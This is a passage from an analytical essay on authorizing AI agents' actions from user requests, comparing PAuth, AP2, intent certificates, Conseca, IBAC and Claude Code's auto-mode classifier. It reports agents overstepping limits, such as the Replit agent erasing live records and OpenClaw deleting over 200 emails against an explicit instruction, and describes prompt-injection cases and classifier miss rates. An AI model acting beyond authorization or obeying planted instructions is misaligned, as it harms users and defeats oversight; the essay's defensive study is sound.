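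Treating a request as authorization for every step it requires could spare users many confirmations. Of the 100 tasks, 44 needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five. A user who had to confirm each call would have had to check account balances and intermediate sums that she had never specified. Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038 on average, depending on the model and the type of task, and each service pays that once per task.

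The 634 blocked calls are good evidence that the signatures, conditions and comparisons work as designed, but little evidence that the rules match what users mean. Once a rule requires exactly $300, the software would let $301 through only if it had a bug. Two of the researchers provided better evidence of that match by reading the slices for all 100 tasks and judging every one correct. But they belonged to the team that had rewritten the tasks to be clear, and an outsider might have judged fewer correct.

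Translation is probably not the bottleneck. The test used four models from 2025, and each produced correct code for every task it was given, although three were given only some of the tasks. Current models should do at least as well on tasks this clear.

### What PAuth assumes

PAuth's guarantee holds only under conditions that Sharma and colleagues state openly:

- The task is unambiguous and self-contained.
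- The user reviews every task carefully before submitting it.
- The screen shows her the text that she is actually signing, and the connections between the parties are secure.
- Each service's model translates the task correctly.
- Each service tells the truth about its own data, so Citi does not lie about a Citi balance.

OAuth also needs an honest screen and secure connections. The demands on the task and on the user are much heavier.

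On translation errors, Sharma and colleagues reply that PAuth blocks everything by default, so a wrong rule will usually block a legitimate call and ask the user an unnecessary question. To let a bad call through, the rule would have to match that call's recipient and amount by accident. This argument is convincing for random errors and for attackers, who want money sent to an account that the task never mentions. It is less convincing for natural misreadings. If "my balance" could mean the current balance or the one on the last statement, the agent's model and the bank's model may well make the same wrong choice, since both are interpreting the same sentence and were probably trained on similar text. The call would then match the rule and go through without the user being asked.

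PAuth also reduces the user's privacy. A service needs the text of a task to check a call against it, so the software sends the text to every connected service. If one request covers a credit card payment and a medical appointment, the bank and the clinic would both see the whole request. Chase would also learn that the payment is a quarter of the Citi balance, and could calculate the balance from that. Sharma and colleagues regard this loss of privacy as unavoidable if the agent isn't trusted, and they argue that a user who links two accounts in one task has consented to it.

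### Purchases while the buyer is away

The same question comes up in online shopping, where a buyer may want an agent to pay while she is away. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who says "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100" and then leaves. The protocol, known as AP2, is an open standard that Google announced in September 2025. Its first version supported purchases with the buyer present, and the current version, 0.2, adds purchases in her absence.

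Before the buyer leaves, the agent must repeat back what it thinks she wants. It then drafts two records called mandates, one setting conditions on what it may buy and the other on the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires a "trusted surface", such as a phone's wallet app, to show her the mandates and forbids that surface from using a language model. She confirms with a fingerprint or something similar, and the surface signs the mandates. These are "open" mandates because they state conditions rather than a particular purchase. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs "closed" mandates for that exact cart and price. The shop and the payment companies use ordinary code to check that the closed mandates satisfy the open ones.

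In the sample mandates in AP2's documentation, a buyer authorizes the purchase of one pair of gold sneakers in a women's size 9, from one named shop, for at most $200. The permission lasts an hour, and the agent completes the purchase at $199. If a shop can't tell whether its offer meets the buyer's conditions, it can require her to return and confirm.

AP2 only partly supports the view that a request is itself permission. Under its stated principle of "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action", the signed mandate authorizes the purchase, not the sentence about the shoes. But AP2, like Sharma and colleagues, doesn't require the user to approve the final operation. If she has approved the conditions, a purchase that meets them is authorized, even if she learns the price afterwards.

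The conditions also allow more than a PAuth slice does. Chase would accept only $300 in the card example, whereas the sneaker mandate accepts any price up to $200. If a mandate listed several shops, a dishonest seller could manipulate an agent into paying $199 for shoes that cost $150 elsewhere. AP2's designers accept that risk. They assume that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker and try to limit the damage it can do.

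A mandate can include only conditions that software can check. AP2's second example is a request for two concert tickets that should be close to the main stage and cost no more than $1,000. The standard has a condition for price but none for distance from the stage. Developers can define new types of condition if they specify how to evaluate them. Until someone defines one for distance, the agent has to turn "close" into a list of acceptable tickets, which may not be on sale yet, or leave it out of the mandate and rely on its own judgment. The standard doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants, so a mistake at this stage will go uncorrected unless the user notices it before she signs.

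Other payment bodies have taken up the approach. Work on AP2 now continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in. Mastercard developed a related scheme, Verifiable Intent, with Google, and it went to the same group in 2026, according to the Universal Commerce Protocol blog. Andrew Shikiar, who runs the alliance, argued in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that shopping by agents needs cryptographic proof of what a person authorized and within what limits.

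EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, has released its own draft framework for purchases by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that it includes "Intent Services", through which banks, shops and card networks could register and look up what a consumer authorized, before or after a payment. In PYMNTS's research, 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorize a payment.

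### The argument

The reasoning behind PAuth can be set out in premises:

1. A user who is entitled to have a task done submits it in concrete terms.
2. Given the facts at the time, carrying out the task faithfully consists of definite operations.
3. Anyone who knowingly submits a concrete task agrees to the operations that make up its faithful execution.
4. Each service can work out which operations those are without relying on the agent.
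5. So each service may accept those operations without asking the user again, and should ask about any others.

Premise 3 is hard to deny for simple tasks. Alice's request to pay Bob $100 is already more specific than a "yes" to transfers in general would be. The premise is also easier to defend than the means principle, since it covers only the operations that make up the task, not everything the result might require.

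The first premise depends on facts outside the request. The signature establishes one of them, who made the request, so a hacker who asks a service to change somebody else's account would have to sign as the owner. Whether the user may delegate the task at all depends on the service's terms and her employer's rules. Sharma and colleagues leave such limits to separate access controls, which can run alongside PAuth.

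Premise 2 is the weakest. The comparison with escrow makes it look stronger than it is, because a house purchase contract is a long document that people negotiate to leave few choices open. Sharma and colleagues also compare PAuth to smart contracts, but these are already written in code. They are programs that run on the Ethereum network and carry out whatever they call for without further approval. Both comparisons show that a sufficiently exact text can authorize a whole series of actions, but few people write to their assistants that exactly.

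### Should anyone approve a goal?

Some engineers reject approving a task in general terms. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* teach that approval "binds one exact effect to one exact state, never a goal." They open with an accident on the programming platform Replit in July 2025, when an agent erased live records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies during a code freeze that its user had repeatedly asked for. No human had seen the exact command before it ran.

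The slides' example of a bad request is "fix grades and notify everyone", given to an agent with full access to the live system. The agent would discover whose grades to change and whom to notify only as it went along. In UT Austin's alternative, the agent first prepares the exact action, such as opening one quiz to one student between 5:40 and 6:30 p.m. A person then approves that action, and the approval works once and expires after 15 minutes. Just before acting, the system checks whether anything relevant has changed, such as whether the student has already attempted the quiz. If something relevant has changed, the agent must prepare a new action and ask again.

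By this standard, the user in the card example never approved a payment of $300, because she never saw that number. Sharma and colleagues can answer that she approved something just as exact. "A quarter of the balance" specifies one amount once the balance is known, whereas "fix grades" doesn't specify anything. This reply seems right, so the objection is much stronger against vague goals than against formulas.

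It also partly applies to formulas. Suppose the user believes her card balance is about $1,200, but fraudulent charges have pushed it to $12,000. PAuth would let the agent pay $3,000, because that is a quarter of the balance. Under UT Austin's procedure, she would see the $3,000 figure before the payment was made and would probably stop it. She could have protected herself by adding "but no more than $500", but only if she had thought of the danger.

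PAuth also checks only the conditions in the task. If Alice has already paid Bob in cash, a human assistant who knows this should not pay him again. The bank would accept the second payment, because nothing in the slice refers to cash. Short expiry times, which AP2 recommends for open mandates, reduce this risk but do not remove it.

A serious drawback of exact approval is that someone has to be available to give it. According to the slides, developers must never treat an absent operator as having given permission. A buyer who wants shoes when the price drops can't approve the exact purchase in advance, so under this rule she would have to wait for a message and respond before the offer ends. That seems too strict for a pair of shoes with a $100 limit. UT Austin's own classification requires exact human approval only for actions with outside consequences, such as sending emails or publishing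 grades, and lets agents read files and make reversible local edits automatically.

### More than one faithful way

Even clear tasks can often be carried out faithfully in several ways, as the slices that Sharma and colleagues chose to publish illustrate. In one task, a user who has moved asks the agent to update her address and standing orders, gives her new landlord's account and rent, and adds "refund that 10.00 I just got from my friend."

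The slice for the refund finds the first of her ten most recent transactions in which she received exactly 10.00, and returns the money to whoever sent it. It doesn't check that the sender is a friend, so if a colleague had sent her the same amount that week, the refund could go to them instead. The slice also requires the subject line "Refund" and the date January 29, 2026, although she mentioned neither. An agent that wrote "Here's your ten back" would follow her request just as faithfully, but the bank would ask her about it because the subject line didn't match.

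The slice for the rent is odder because, as printed, it requires the existing scheduled payment to already name the new landlord as recipient. Someone who has just moved would normally have a payment that still goes to the old landlord, so the slice would block the update she asked for. The task passed, so the test account may have contained data that made this work. Still, two researchers had inspected these slices and found that they captured what the tasks implied.

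The shopping task has a similar gap. The user writes that she doesn't want to spend more than $80, asks for the cheapest item under that price, and tells the agent to "checkout everything". Sharma and colleagues write that the bank's rule compares the item's price with the budget and then allows a payment equal to the cart total. If her cart already contained a $200 jacket, the rule would apparently let the agent pay for that too. That payment would fit her instruction to "checkout everything" but exceed her $80 limit.

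PAuth handles Lewis's puzzle about which ways of doing a permitted thing become permissible by choosing one way and asking the user about the rest. When the choice concerns a subject line, the worst result is an unnecessary question. But the agent and the server may also make the same choice about which friend or which budget, and then PAuth enforces a decision the user never made, without asking her.

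### Is ambiguity a separate problem?

Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguous requests and excessive permissions as separate problems, in reply to the objection that ordinary language is too ambiguous to yield exact permissions. OAuth gives an agent too much power even when the request is as clear as Alice's payment to Bob. PAuth solves the permissions problem and leaves ambiguity to other methods. They suggest that the agent restate the task and the user confirm it, much as a travel agent reads back an itinerary before booking. They also expect PAuth to encourage clarity, because vague tasks lead to extra questions that agents and users have reason to avoid.

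The reply succeeds as a defense of PAuth against OAuth. A system that handles clear requests correctly is better than one that handles none correctly, and the bank example shows that the improvement is large.

If the agent must first restate the task and get the user's approval, then that approval authorizes the operations, rather than her original request. This concedes much of the claim that a request authorizes whatever it takes to carry it out. Implicit authorization then comes quite close to AP2's signed mandates, except that the user approves an English text instead of a list of conditions. She still doesn't have to grant broad powers separately or answer a question at every step, so most of the practical benefit remains.

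The restatement also comes from the agent, which PAuth's design assumes may be working for an attacker. A compromised agent could restate "pay Bob" with someone else's account number. The user would sign it, every bank would derive its slice correctly from the signed text, and the payment would pass every check. PAuth would then be relying entirely on its assumption that the user reviews each task carefully before submitting it.

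## The view that a request may narrow permissions but never widen them

PAuth lets a bank accept a payment because the user asked for it, even if she never gave her agent a general power to make payments. More cautious designers hold that someone must already have granted the agent that power, and that a request only determines how much of it the agent may use for the task.

Zhu and Wang express this as an ordering between policies. Let *P*₀ be the static policy, the rules that fix an agent's static permissions, and let *P*(*u*) be the policy in force while the agent works on a request *u*. Their rule is *P*(*u*) ⪯ *P*₀, where ⪯ means "no more permissive than". A request works like a command in Lewis's game, which can only remove options. The rule also has the difficulty that Lewis noticed. If the static policy doesn't already cover the task, the agent has no permitted way to do it.

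Designers accept that drawback because software will sometimes misread requests. If a request can only narrow permissions, no misreading can give the agent more permissions than it already had.

### An instruction is not a limit

The easiest way to narrow an agent's permissions is to tell it what not to do. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, tried this with OpenClaw in February 2026. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to." The agent had behaved well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but on her real inbox it deleted more than 200 emails. Krebs on Security (2026) described screenshots of her messages ordering it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and wrote that she had to run to her Mac mini.

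Yue's request clearly forbade deletion until she approved it. But the agent had a working delete tool, and the only safeguard against its use was the model's tendency to do as she asked. The weeks of testing could show only that the agent usually obeyed. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, concludes that an instruction in natural language "is not necessarily an enforced authorization boundary". To enforce one, Yue would have needed separate software that checked each tool call and refused deletions, whatever the model decided.

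South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, had already argued that natural language should not be the only mechanism for setting policy. Terms like "sensitive data" and "private emails" can mean different things in different contexts, and conflicting instructions make the ambiguity worse. They would start with structured limits on resources, such as files, tools and accounts, because ordinary software can enforce these exactly. A language model may still help by translating the user's instructions into these limits. In their example, a user lets an agent read and write the directories about "projectAlpha" but not the financial folders. The model writes a formal policy that lists the project's directories and denies access to one called "financials2023", and the user corrects it if necessary.

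Part of their case has weakened since January 2025, because newer models misread clear sentences less often. But a phrase like "private emails" is still unclear, even to a better model, if the user hasn't decided whether a message from her accountant is private. Yue's experience supports their view for a reason unrelated to vagueness, because her agent disobeyed an instruction with only one reasonable reading.

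Limiting which resources an agent can use doesn't ensure that it uses them only as the task requires. South and colleagues acknowledge that structured policies suit open-ended tasks poorly. An agent with permission to write to the projectAlpha directories can overwrite every file in them, even if the user only wanted it to fix a typo. To prevent that, a system must also derive limits from the task.

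### Whose intent?

People who build such systems usually say they enforce the user's "intent". Zhu and Wang distinguish three possible meanings of the word. Expressed intent is the request as the user stated it. Inferred intent is the software's interpretation of the request. Authorized intent is the part of that interpretation that the static policy permits.

Suppose an employee asks her agent to send this month's complaints to Priya. The software interprets this as an instruction to email 40 records to Priya Shah in sales. If company policy forbids agents from emailing customers' phone numbers, the authorized intent is the same email without the phone numbers.

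The term "authorized intent" is a little misleading because it is based on the software's interpretation of the request. If the employee meant Priya Rao in legal but the software chose Priya Shah, an email to Shah still counts as authorized intent because the company would allow it, even though nobody entitled to authorize it has done so.

Companies that sell or promote these systems use "intent" much more loosely. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, uses it to mean what the agent is trying to accomplish and recommends comparing that with the task the agent was authorized to do. Databricks, a data company, checks actions against a purpose declared for the session. PlainID, which sells authorization software, counts the time of day, the location and the previous steps as part of intent. Bhatnagar, in *Intent as a Security Boundary*, finds intent in the system prompt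 (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the workflow definition and even the sequence of calls. The "Intent Token" proposed in a draft posted with the IETF, which publishes internet standards, is closer to AP2's mandates. A person declares what an agent may do, and a digital signature binds the agent's actions to that declaration.

These meanings differ when an attacker takes control of an agent. If a planted instruction causes the agent to try to export a customer database, its sequence of calls will fit that aim. Only the user's request provides a reason to refuse the export. A system can use the agent's behavior to help detect an attack, but not to establish what the user permitted.

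### A certificate for "this period's records"

In Zhu and Wang's design, every tool call passes through a gateway, a server between the agent and the application's data. The gateway turns each request into an intent certificate, a short-lived record of what the request covers. Their main example is an agent whose credentials let it read and export a company's records. A user asks it to show her this period's records and summarize any anomalies.

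A classifier, which may be a language model, reads her message but not attachments or tool outputs. It produces a certificate that limits actions to reading and summarizing, limits resources to records from the current period, and rules out two effects, exports and changes. Before the agent's model starts to plan, the gateway removes the export tool from the list of tools given to the model. If the model calls that tool by name anyway, the gateway refuses. It also refuses an attempt to read last year's records, because the certificate doesn't cover those dates, even though it permits the tool. The gateway still applies the static policy, so if company rules restrict the agent to certain dates, a request for earlier records fails whatever the certificate contains.

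The classifier has to decide what "this period" means. In the paper, a sample certificate for reading and summarizing records covers June 10 to June 17, 2026. That range would suit someone who reviews records weekly. For an accountant who means the second quarter, it would exclude most of the records she asked for, and she might not notice that the summary left out April and May.

When a request is specific, the certificate's limits can be quite exact. If a user asks for a new entry with an amount of 23.50, the gateway rejects one for 2,350. If she asks the agent to delete record 123, the agent can't delete record 124 instead. Even for record 123, the gateway first calculates the deletion's effects and holds it for review, as it does with other risky actions. If the classifier has low confidence about a request, the gateway prompts the user to clarify.

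The gateway issues several certificates for a request with several steps. Zhu and Wang consider the request "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve". One certificate for the whole request would let the agent delete records while it was still looking for duplicates. The gateway instead issues one certificate for finding and showing the duplicates, and another for the deletion only after the user has chosen a record and confirmed.

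### What the design guarantees

The gateway lets a call proceed only if the static policy allows it, the certificate is valid and the call is consistent with the certificate. A mistake in the certificate therefore cannot allow a call that the static policy forbids. This holds even if an attacker controls the classifier, provided every call goes through the gateway.

Keeping the agent within the request is much harder. Let *G*(*u*) be the set of actions that the request *u* really covers, and let *C* be the set that the certificate permits. Zhu and Wang show that an action the gateway executes will be in *G*(*u*) if two conditions hold:

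- *C* ⊆ *G*(*u*), so the certificate permits nothing that the request doesn't cover.
- The gateway never underestimates an action's effects. A tool that claims to update one record must not quietly update fifty.

The argument is valid, but nearly all the difficulty is in the first condition. For their tests, Zhu and Wang wrote down *G*(*u*) for each task themselves. In ordinary use nobody has done that, and a gateway that could look up what a request covers wouldn't need a classifier. If the user wants a summary but the classifier wrongly gives them a certificate for exporting everything, the gateway will permit the export, because the agent's credentials allow it.

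The guarantee that always holds is therefore only as strong as the static policy, so it provides little protection when an agent's permissions are as broad as those of Parkinson and colleagues' coding assistant.

### What the trials found

Zhu and Wang ran 306 trials of the whole system, testing each of 34 invented tasks three times on each of three language models. Of these, 108 involved ordinary requests and 198 involved attacks or ambiguous requests.

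The system completed no unsafe action in the 198 trials. In 40 of them, though, the gateway accepted a draft of an action that the request didn't cover, with rates from 9% to 27% depending on the model. Zhu and Wang count these drafts as failures, or "unsafe accepted authority", because a draft stays in the system and a busy reviewer might approve it. In 24 cases, the agent drafted an entry with an inflated amount that the certificate didn't rule out. In the other 16, a misleading tool description led the model to draft something the user hadn't asked for.

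The zero is less impressive because the system also completed none of the 108 ordinary trials without review. It produced a draft for review in 36 of them, and in 67 the model wrote a malformed call. A system that can't finish harmless tasks is unlikely to finish harmful ones. Zhu and Wang also didn't run the same models with only the static policy and its review steps, so their results don't show how much the certificates contributed. In an earlier test with 176 scripted cases and no language model, the static policy and review steps alone prevented every unsafe action from completing.

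The scripted test is better evidence for the certificates. Without them, every attack or ambiguous case left a risky and unnecessary tool visible to the agent or let a mismatched action through. When Zhu and Wang wrote the certificates themselves, none did, and the gateway hid 76% of the tools on average. Checking calls against a correct certificate seems to work well, as PAuth's check does once a bank has the right rule.

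Producing a correct certificate is harder. When Zhu and Wang tested the same three models on this step, the models identified the general kind of action in 73% to 85% of cases but the exact resources in only 18% to 58%. These open-weight models were well behind the best ones available now, so the figures probably overstate the problem. But stricter checks also eliminate legitimate drafts, and a better model may not prevent that. When Zhu and Wang applied such checks to the recorded trials, the number of unsafe drafts fell from 40 to zero, but the number of legitimate drafts also fell, from 36 to 15.

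### A policy for each task

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) describe a related system from Google called Conseca. A language model writes a new policy for each request, and ordinary code checks every action against it. The model sees the request, the tool documentation and some information the developer trusts, such as email addresses and file names, but not the contents of emails. The policies can only restrict what the agent's tools already do.

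In one example, Alice asks her agent to "get unread emails related to work and respond to any that are urgent". Conseca's policy forbids the agent to delete emails. It allows the agent to send one only if the sender is Alice, the recipient has a work.com address and the subject contains "urgent". Each rule comes with a plain-English reason so that people can check it.

The example also shows that a sensible policy can easily miss what the user meant. The policy would block a normal reply to an urgent email headed "Server down", since its subject would normally be "Re: Server down". The policy also doesn't check the body of the message, so the agent could send a colleague anything under an "urgent" subject. The reason given for the rule limits recipients to users on Alice's list of work addresses, but the rule itself allows any address at work.com. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to catch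 such mismatches.

They tested Conseca on 20 tasks that they wrote themselves, and compared it with three simpler arrangements. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Policy | Tasks completed (of 20) | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Static: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |
| Static: no changes of any kind | 0.0 | Yes |

The inappropriate action was a response to a planted email with instructions to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to a certain employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort her email. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, which was to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. A single attack is weak evidence of security. The comparison of completed tasks is more useful because it suggests that a tailored policy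 need not prevent many more tasks than a crude one. The agent was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model that failed six of the tasks even with no policy.

### Permissions as a list of entries

A 2026 proposal called IBAC, short for intent-based access control, turns requests into something even simpler. *Your AI Agent Has Root Access to Your Life. It Shouldn’t* explains it with a user who wants to email Bob a summary of a meeting report. A language model reads the request along with the user's address book, and writes three entries (the technical term is tuples):

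- `contacts:lookup#bob`
- `file:read#/docs/meeting-notes.pdf`
- `email:send#bob@company.com`

Before each tool call, a separate authorization program looks for a matching entry, which takes about nine milliseconds. If the report contains a planted instruction to forward it to an attacker, the agent may try, but the program blocks the call because there is no entry for the attacker's address. In one trial, an agent following a planted instruction tried ten times to create a calendar event, failed every time, and then answered the user's question.

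IBAC can interpret requests strictly or permissively. On AgentDojo, strict mode blocked all 240 attacks but completed only 33.3% of tasks without asking the user for more permissions. Permissive mode completed 65.8%, but three attacks succeeded, all by exploiting entries with a wildcard, such as permission to email anyone.

In strict mode, tasks failed because the agent lacked permission for steps such as searching for a file or looking up a contact. A human assistant wouldn't need separate permission for those steps, since actual authority under the law of agency includes incidental steps. Strict mode leaves out this rule, and permissive mode is meant to restore it by predicting which extra steps the user would accept. The three breaches suggest that the predicted permissions should name particular objects. A permission to search the user's files for the report would have helped the agent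 without helping an attacker who wanted to send email.

IBAC can be consistent with the rule against widening, even though its agent can do nothing until a request creates some entries. *Task-Based Authorization*, from OpenFGA, the program IBAC uses to store and check entries, recommends the same approach, in which agents start with no permissions and gain them as tasks require. The upper limit on an agent's permissions matters more than the starting point, because an agent that starts with nothing and gains what the request covers can end up with the same permissions as one that starts with everything and loses the rest, as long as both have the same limit.

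IBAC's upper limit is weaker than Zhu and Wang's. It consists of the agent's credentials and a list of forbidden operations, such as running system commands, that neither a request nor the user's approval can override. The list blocks only dangers that someone anticipated, whereas Zhu and Wang's static policy also forbids operations that nobody considered.

### Matching tools to tasks

All these systems depend on software that can tell which permissions a task needs. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (2025), by El Helou, Troiani and colleagues at Cisco, introduces a dataset called ASTRA to measure this ability. They want the server that issues access tokens to compare each scope an agent requests with the task the user gave it.

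They collected tools from 12 real services, including GitHub and Wikipedia, and had the model GPT-4o write tasks that required one to three of the tools without naming them. Each task came with some tools it needed and some it didn't. A matcher, also built on GPT-4o, then judged the tools one at a time.

For tasks that needed one tool, the matcher was right 96% of the time. Accuracy fell to 86% for two tools and 72% for three, mostly because the matcher refused tools that the task required. On three-tool tasks, it approved only 57% of the necessary tools. An agent usually needs all of them, and counted by task, the matcher wrongly withheld access 78% of the time. About a fifth of the tools it approved for these tasks were wrong, and those errors are dangerous.

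Wording made a large difference. The matcher approved 86% of the necessary tools on three-tool tasks from another dataset, Toucan, where requests often list the actions one by one. A user who writes "find the invoice, then email it to Sam" is easier to interpret than one who writes "Sam still needs the invoice". Newer models should do much better than GPT-4o on both datasets. But ASTRA is too easy in another respect, because it tests only which tools a task needs. A matcher that correctly approves an email tool for Sam's invoice must still identify the right Sam and the right invoice.

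Errors of this kind make the narrowing rule somewhat harder to maintain. Wrongly withheld access is safe but annoying, and users or administrators who often run into it may loosen the checks.

### Requests for new access

The rule has no obvious way to handle a request for access that nobody has granted. Help desks often receive such requests, and a system that could only narrow permissions would have to refuse every one.

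*Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (Wessner, Meuser and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for handling access requests written in ordinary language. In its main example, a user from one university laboratory writes "I need to do experiments with the robot arm", but the arm belongs to another laboratory. A language model looks up who the user is and which service controls the arm, then writes a precise proposal to let user 101 access service 107. Ordinary code works out how the access rules would have to change. The system then asks the people responsible for both laboratories, and the change takes effect only if both agree.

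The request leads to wider permissions here only because the equipment's owners grant them. However clearly the user asks, she can only apply for access to another laboratory's equipment, not authorize it, and the model plays no part in the decision.

Wessner and colleagues tested how accurately models translate requests into proposals. They wrote 450 requests based on 50 situations and counted a translation as correct only if it matched the expected proposal exactly. In a small network, the best model, GPT-4.1, got 96.9% right. It made no mistakes when requests included the exact identifiers, but got 94.7% right when they only implied what the user needed, as in "gitlab is not working". Accuracy reached 98.7% when software first picked out the relevant parts of the organization's records.

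Human approval may not catch the remaining errors. Suppose the user asks for "our GitLab" and the model picks another department's. The owner of that server can judge whether she may have access, but not whether she asked for it. An owner who trusts her may well approve the change, giving her access she never wanted. Only the user can reliably spot this mistake, so she should see the proposal too.

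The rule against widening seems clearly right in the robot arm example, because the person making the request is not the person entitled to grant access. Alice's payment to Bob is a harder case because she owns the account, yet a strict version of the rule still requires her to grant the power to make transfers separately from her request.

That separate grant can make her less safe, because if the bank offers only a general permission for transfers, that permission may remain after the payment. The rule can also encourage organizations to grant the excess permissions it was meant to contain. If requests can't add permissions, an agent fails whenever its static permissions are too narrow, and the easiest remedy is to widen them permanently.

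If the bank can issue a permission for this payment alone, the danger disappears, but little reason remains to require a separate grant, because Alice has already said what she wants and nobody else needs to consent. Granting the permission still gives her a chance to notice that the software has picked the wrong Bob. Whether that is worth the interruption depends on how often the software makes such mistakes and how easily she could get the money back.

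## Using a model to judge whether the user authorized an action

PAuth, Zhu and Wang's gateway, and IBAC all turn a request into rules that ordinary software enforces. A system can instead treat the request as evidence of what the user authorized and have a second model read it each time the agent proposes a risky action. This suits long programming jobs because nobody has to predict which operations the task will need, but each approval is only as reliable as the second model's judgment.

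Auto mode, the permission system in Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, is the best-documented example. Anthropic described its design and first test results in March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that it became the default on most subscription plans that August, after tests in which it blocked more dangerous commands than human reviewers did.

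### Which actions reach the classifier

In its older mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Auto mode lets it read files and search text unchecked because these actions change nothing. It also lets through edits to files inside the project, since programmers keep a history of those files and can undo a bad edit. A model that Anthropic calls the classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system, which can do almost anything), requests to websites, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

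Users can exempt more actions by writing their own rules. Auto mode keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter. It suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

The classifier reviews an action in two stages. It first answers only yes or no, and is instructed to err toward blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it answers. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent must stop and consult the user.

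### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's messages because the agent could use them to get an action allowed, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved it earlier. It also removes tool outputs, where planted instructions usually appear. When Anthropic restored both, the classifier did worse on real cases of overreach, in which an agent that is trying to help goes beyond what the user authorized.

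Leaving out tool outputs can hide evidence the classifier needs. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a list of jobs or made it up.

Anthropic also tried showing the classifier only the tool calls. This version let the fewest dangerous actions through, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. A command to delete a branch looks the same whether the user requested the deletion or the agent decided on it without being asked. Without the user's messages, the classifier can judge only how dangerous an action is, and users often have good reasons to request dangerous actions.

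Anthropic's main rule for reading those messages is that "everything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise." The classifier should treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission to make repairs. In one incident, a user wrote "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name. Auto mode would block the cancellation because the job might have belonged to somebody else.

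Taken literally, the rule would stop nearly all work, because agents choose most of their own steps. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* gives the user's words a narrower role. The classifier first applies hard denials, which no request can lift. The built-in hard denial covers sending private data to outsiders. The classifier then applies soft denials, which cover actions such as deploying software to live systems, and any exceptions to them that the user or an administrator has written. If a soft denial still applies, the action can go ahead only if the user's message "directly and specifically" describes it. An action that matches no denial apparently doesn't need to appear in the user's messages.

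The classifier also has to distinguish the user's instructions from another agent's. Claude Code can hand part of a task to a second agent, which takes its instructions from the first. A classifier that checked only the second agent would treat those instructions as the user's, so any action they called for would look authorized. Auto mode therefore checks the handover, while it is still clear that the instructions came from the first agent.

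Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push until I review", the classifier should block pushes, which send changes to the shared copy of the code. But Claude Code condenses long conversations to save space, which may remove the message. Alice's "no payments until Friday" could be lost the same way. Anthropic recommends a written rule for any limit that has to last.

### How often it was right

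Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions in March 2026. The first was 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees' work. The second was 52 real cases of overreach, from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders.

| Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
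| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage approved most of the ordinary actions that the first had flagged, but also some of the dangerous ones. The 0.4% is about 40 actions in 10,000, and after a wrong block the agent usually only has to retry. The 17% is about nine actions out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

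*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 much harder requests, which made the goal clear but left open the target, the extent of the change or the level of risk. The agent responded with 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that exceeded what the user had authorized. One reason was that 93 of the 253 were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. When the agent lacked the usual command for a cleanup job, it often edited the underlying files instead.

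The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did review. It approved 70.3% of those that went too far and 68.1% of the acceptable ones, so its approval was almost no evidence of whether the user had authorized the action. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they chose requests for their ambiguity. Their results also predate Anthropic's changes to the classifier. After Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, its miss rate on attacks devised by Apollo Research, a safety company, fell from 12% to 7%.

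### Approval that covers something else

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but accepted words that looked like approval without checking whether they covered the action's effect.

In Anthropic's example, a user tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review). The agent force-pushes, replacing the shared copy of a branch with its own version. The classifier checks the force-push against the user's instruction and allows it.

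This mistake is easier to make than it sounds. Programmers often tidy a pull request by merging many small changes into one, and they normally need a force-push to publish the result. This is routine on a branch that only the user works on, but if a colleague has recently added work, the force-push can erase it. A classifier that approves the force-push because the user asked for a tidy pull request is applying the means principle without accounting for a loss that the user might not accept.

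The user has authorized a proposed action only if a reasonable reader would conclude that she accepted all of its effects. In these misses, the classifier seems to treat an action as authorized if she accepted some of its effects. It makes the same mistake when it treats her approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one.

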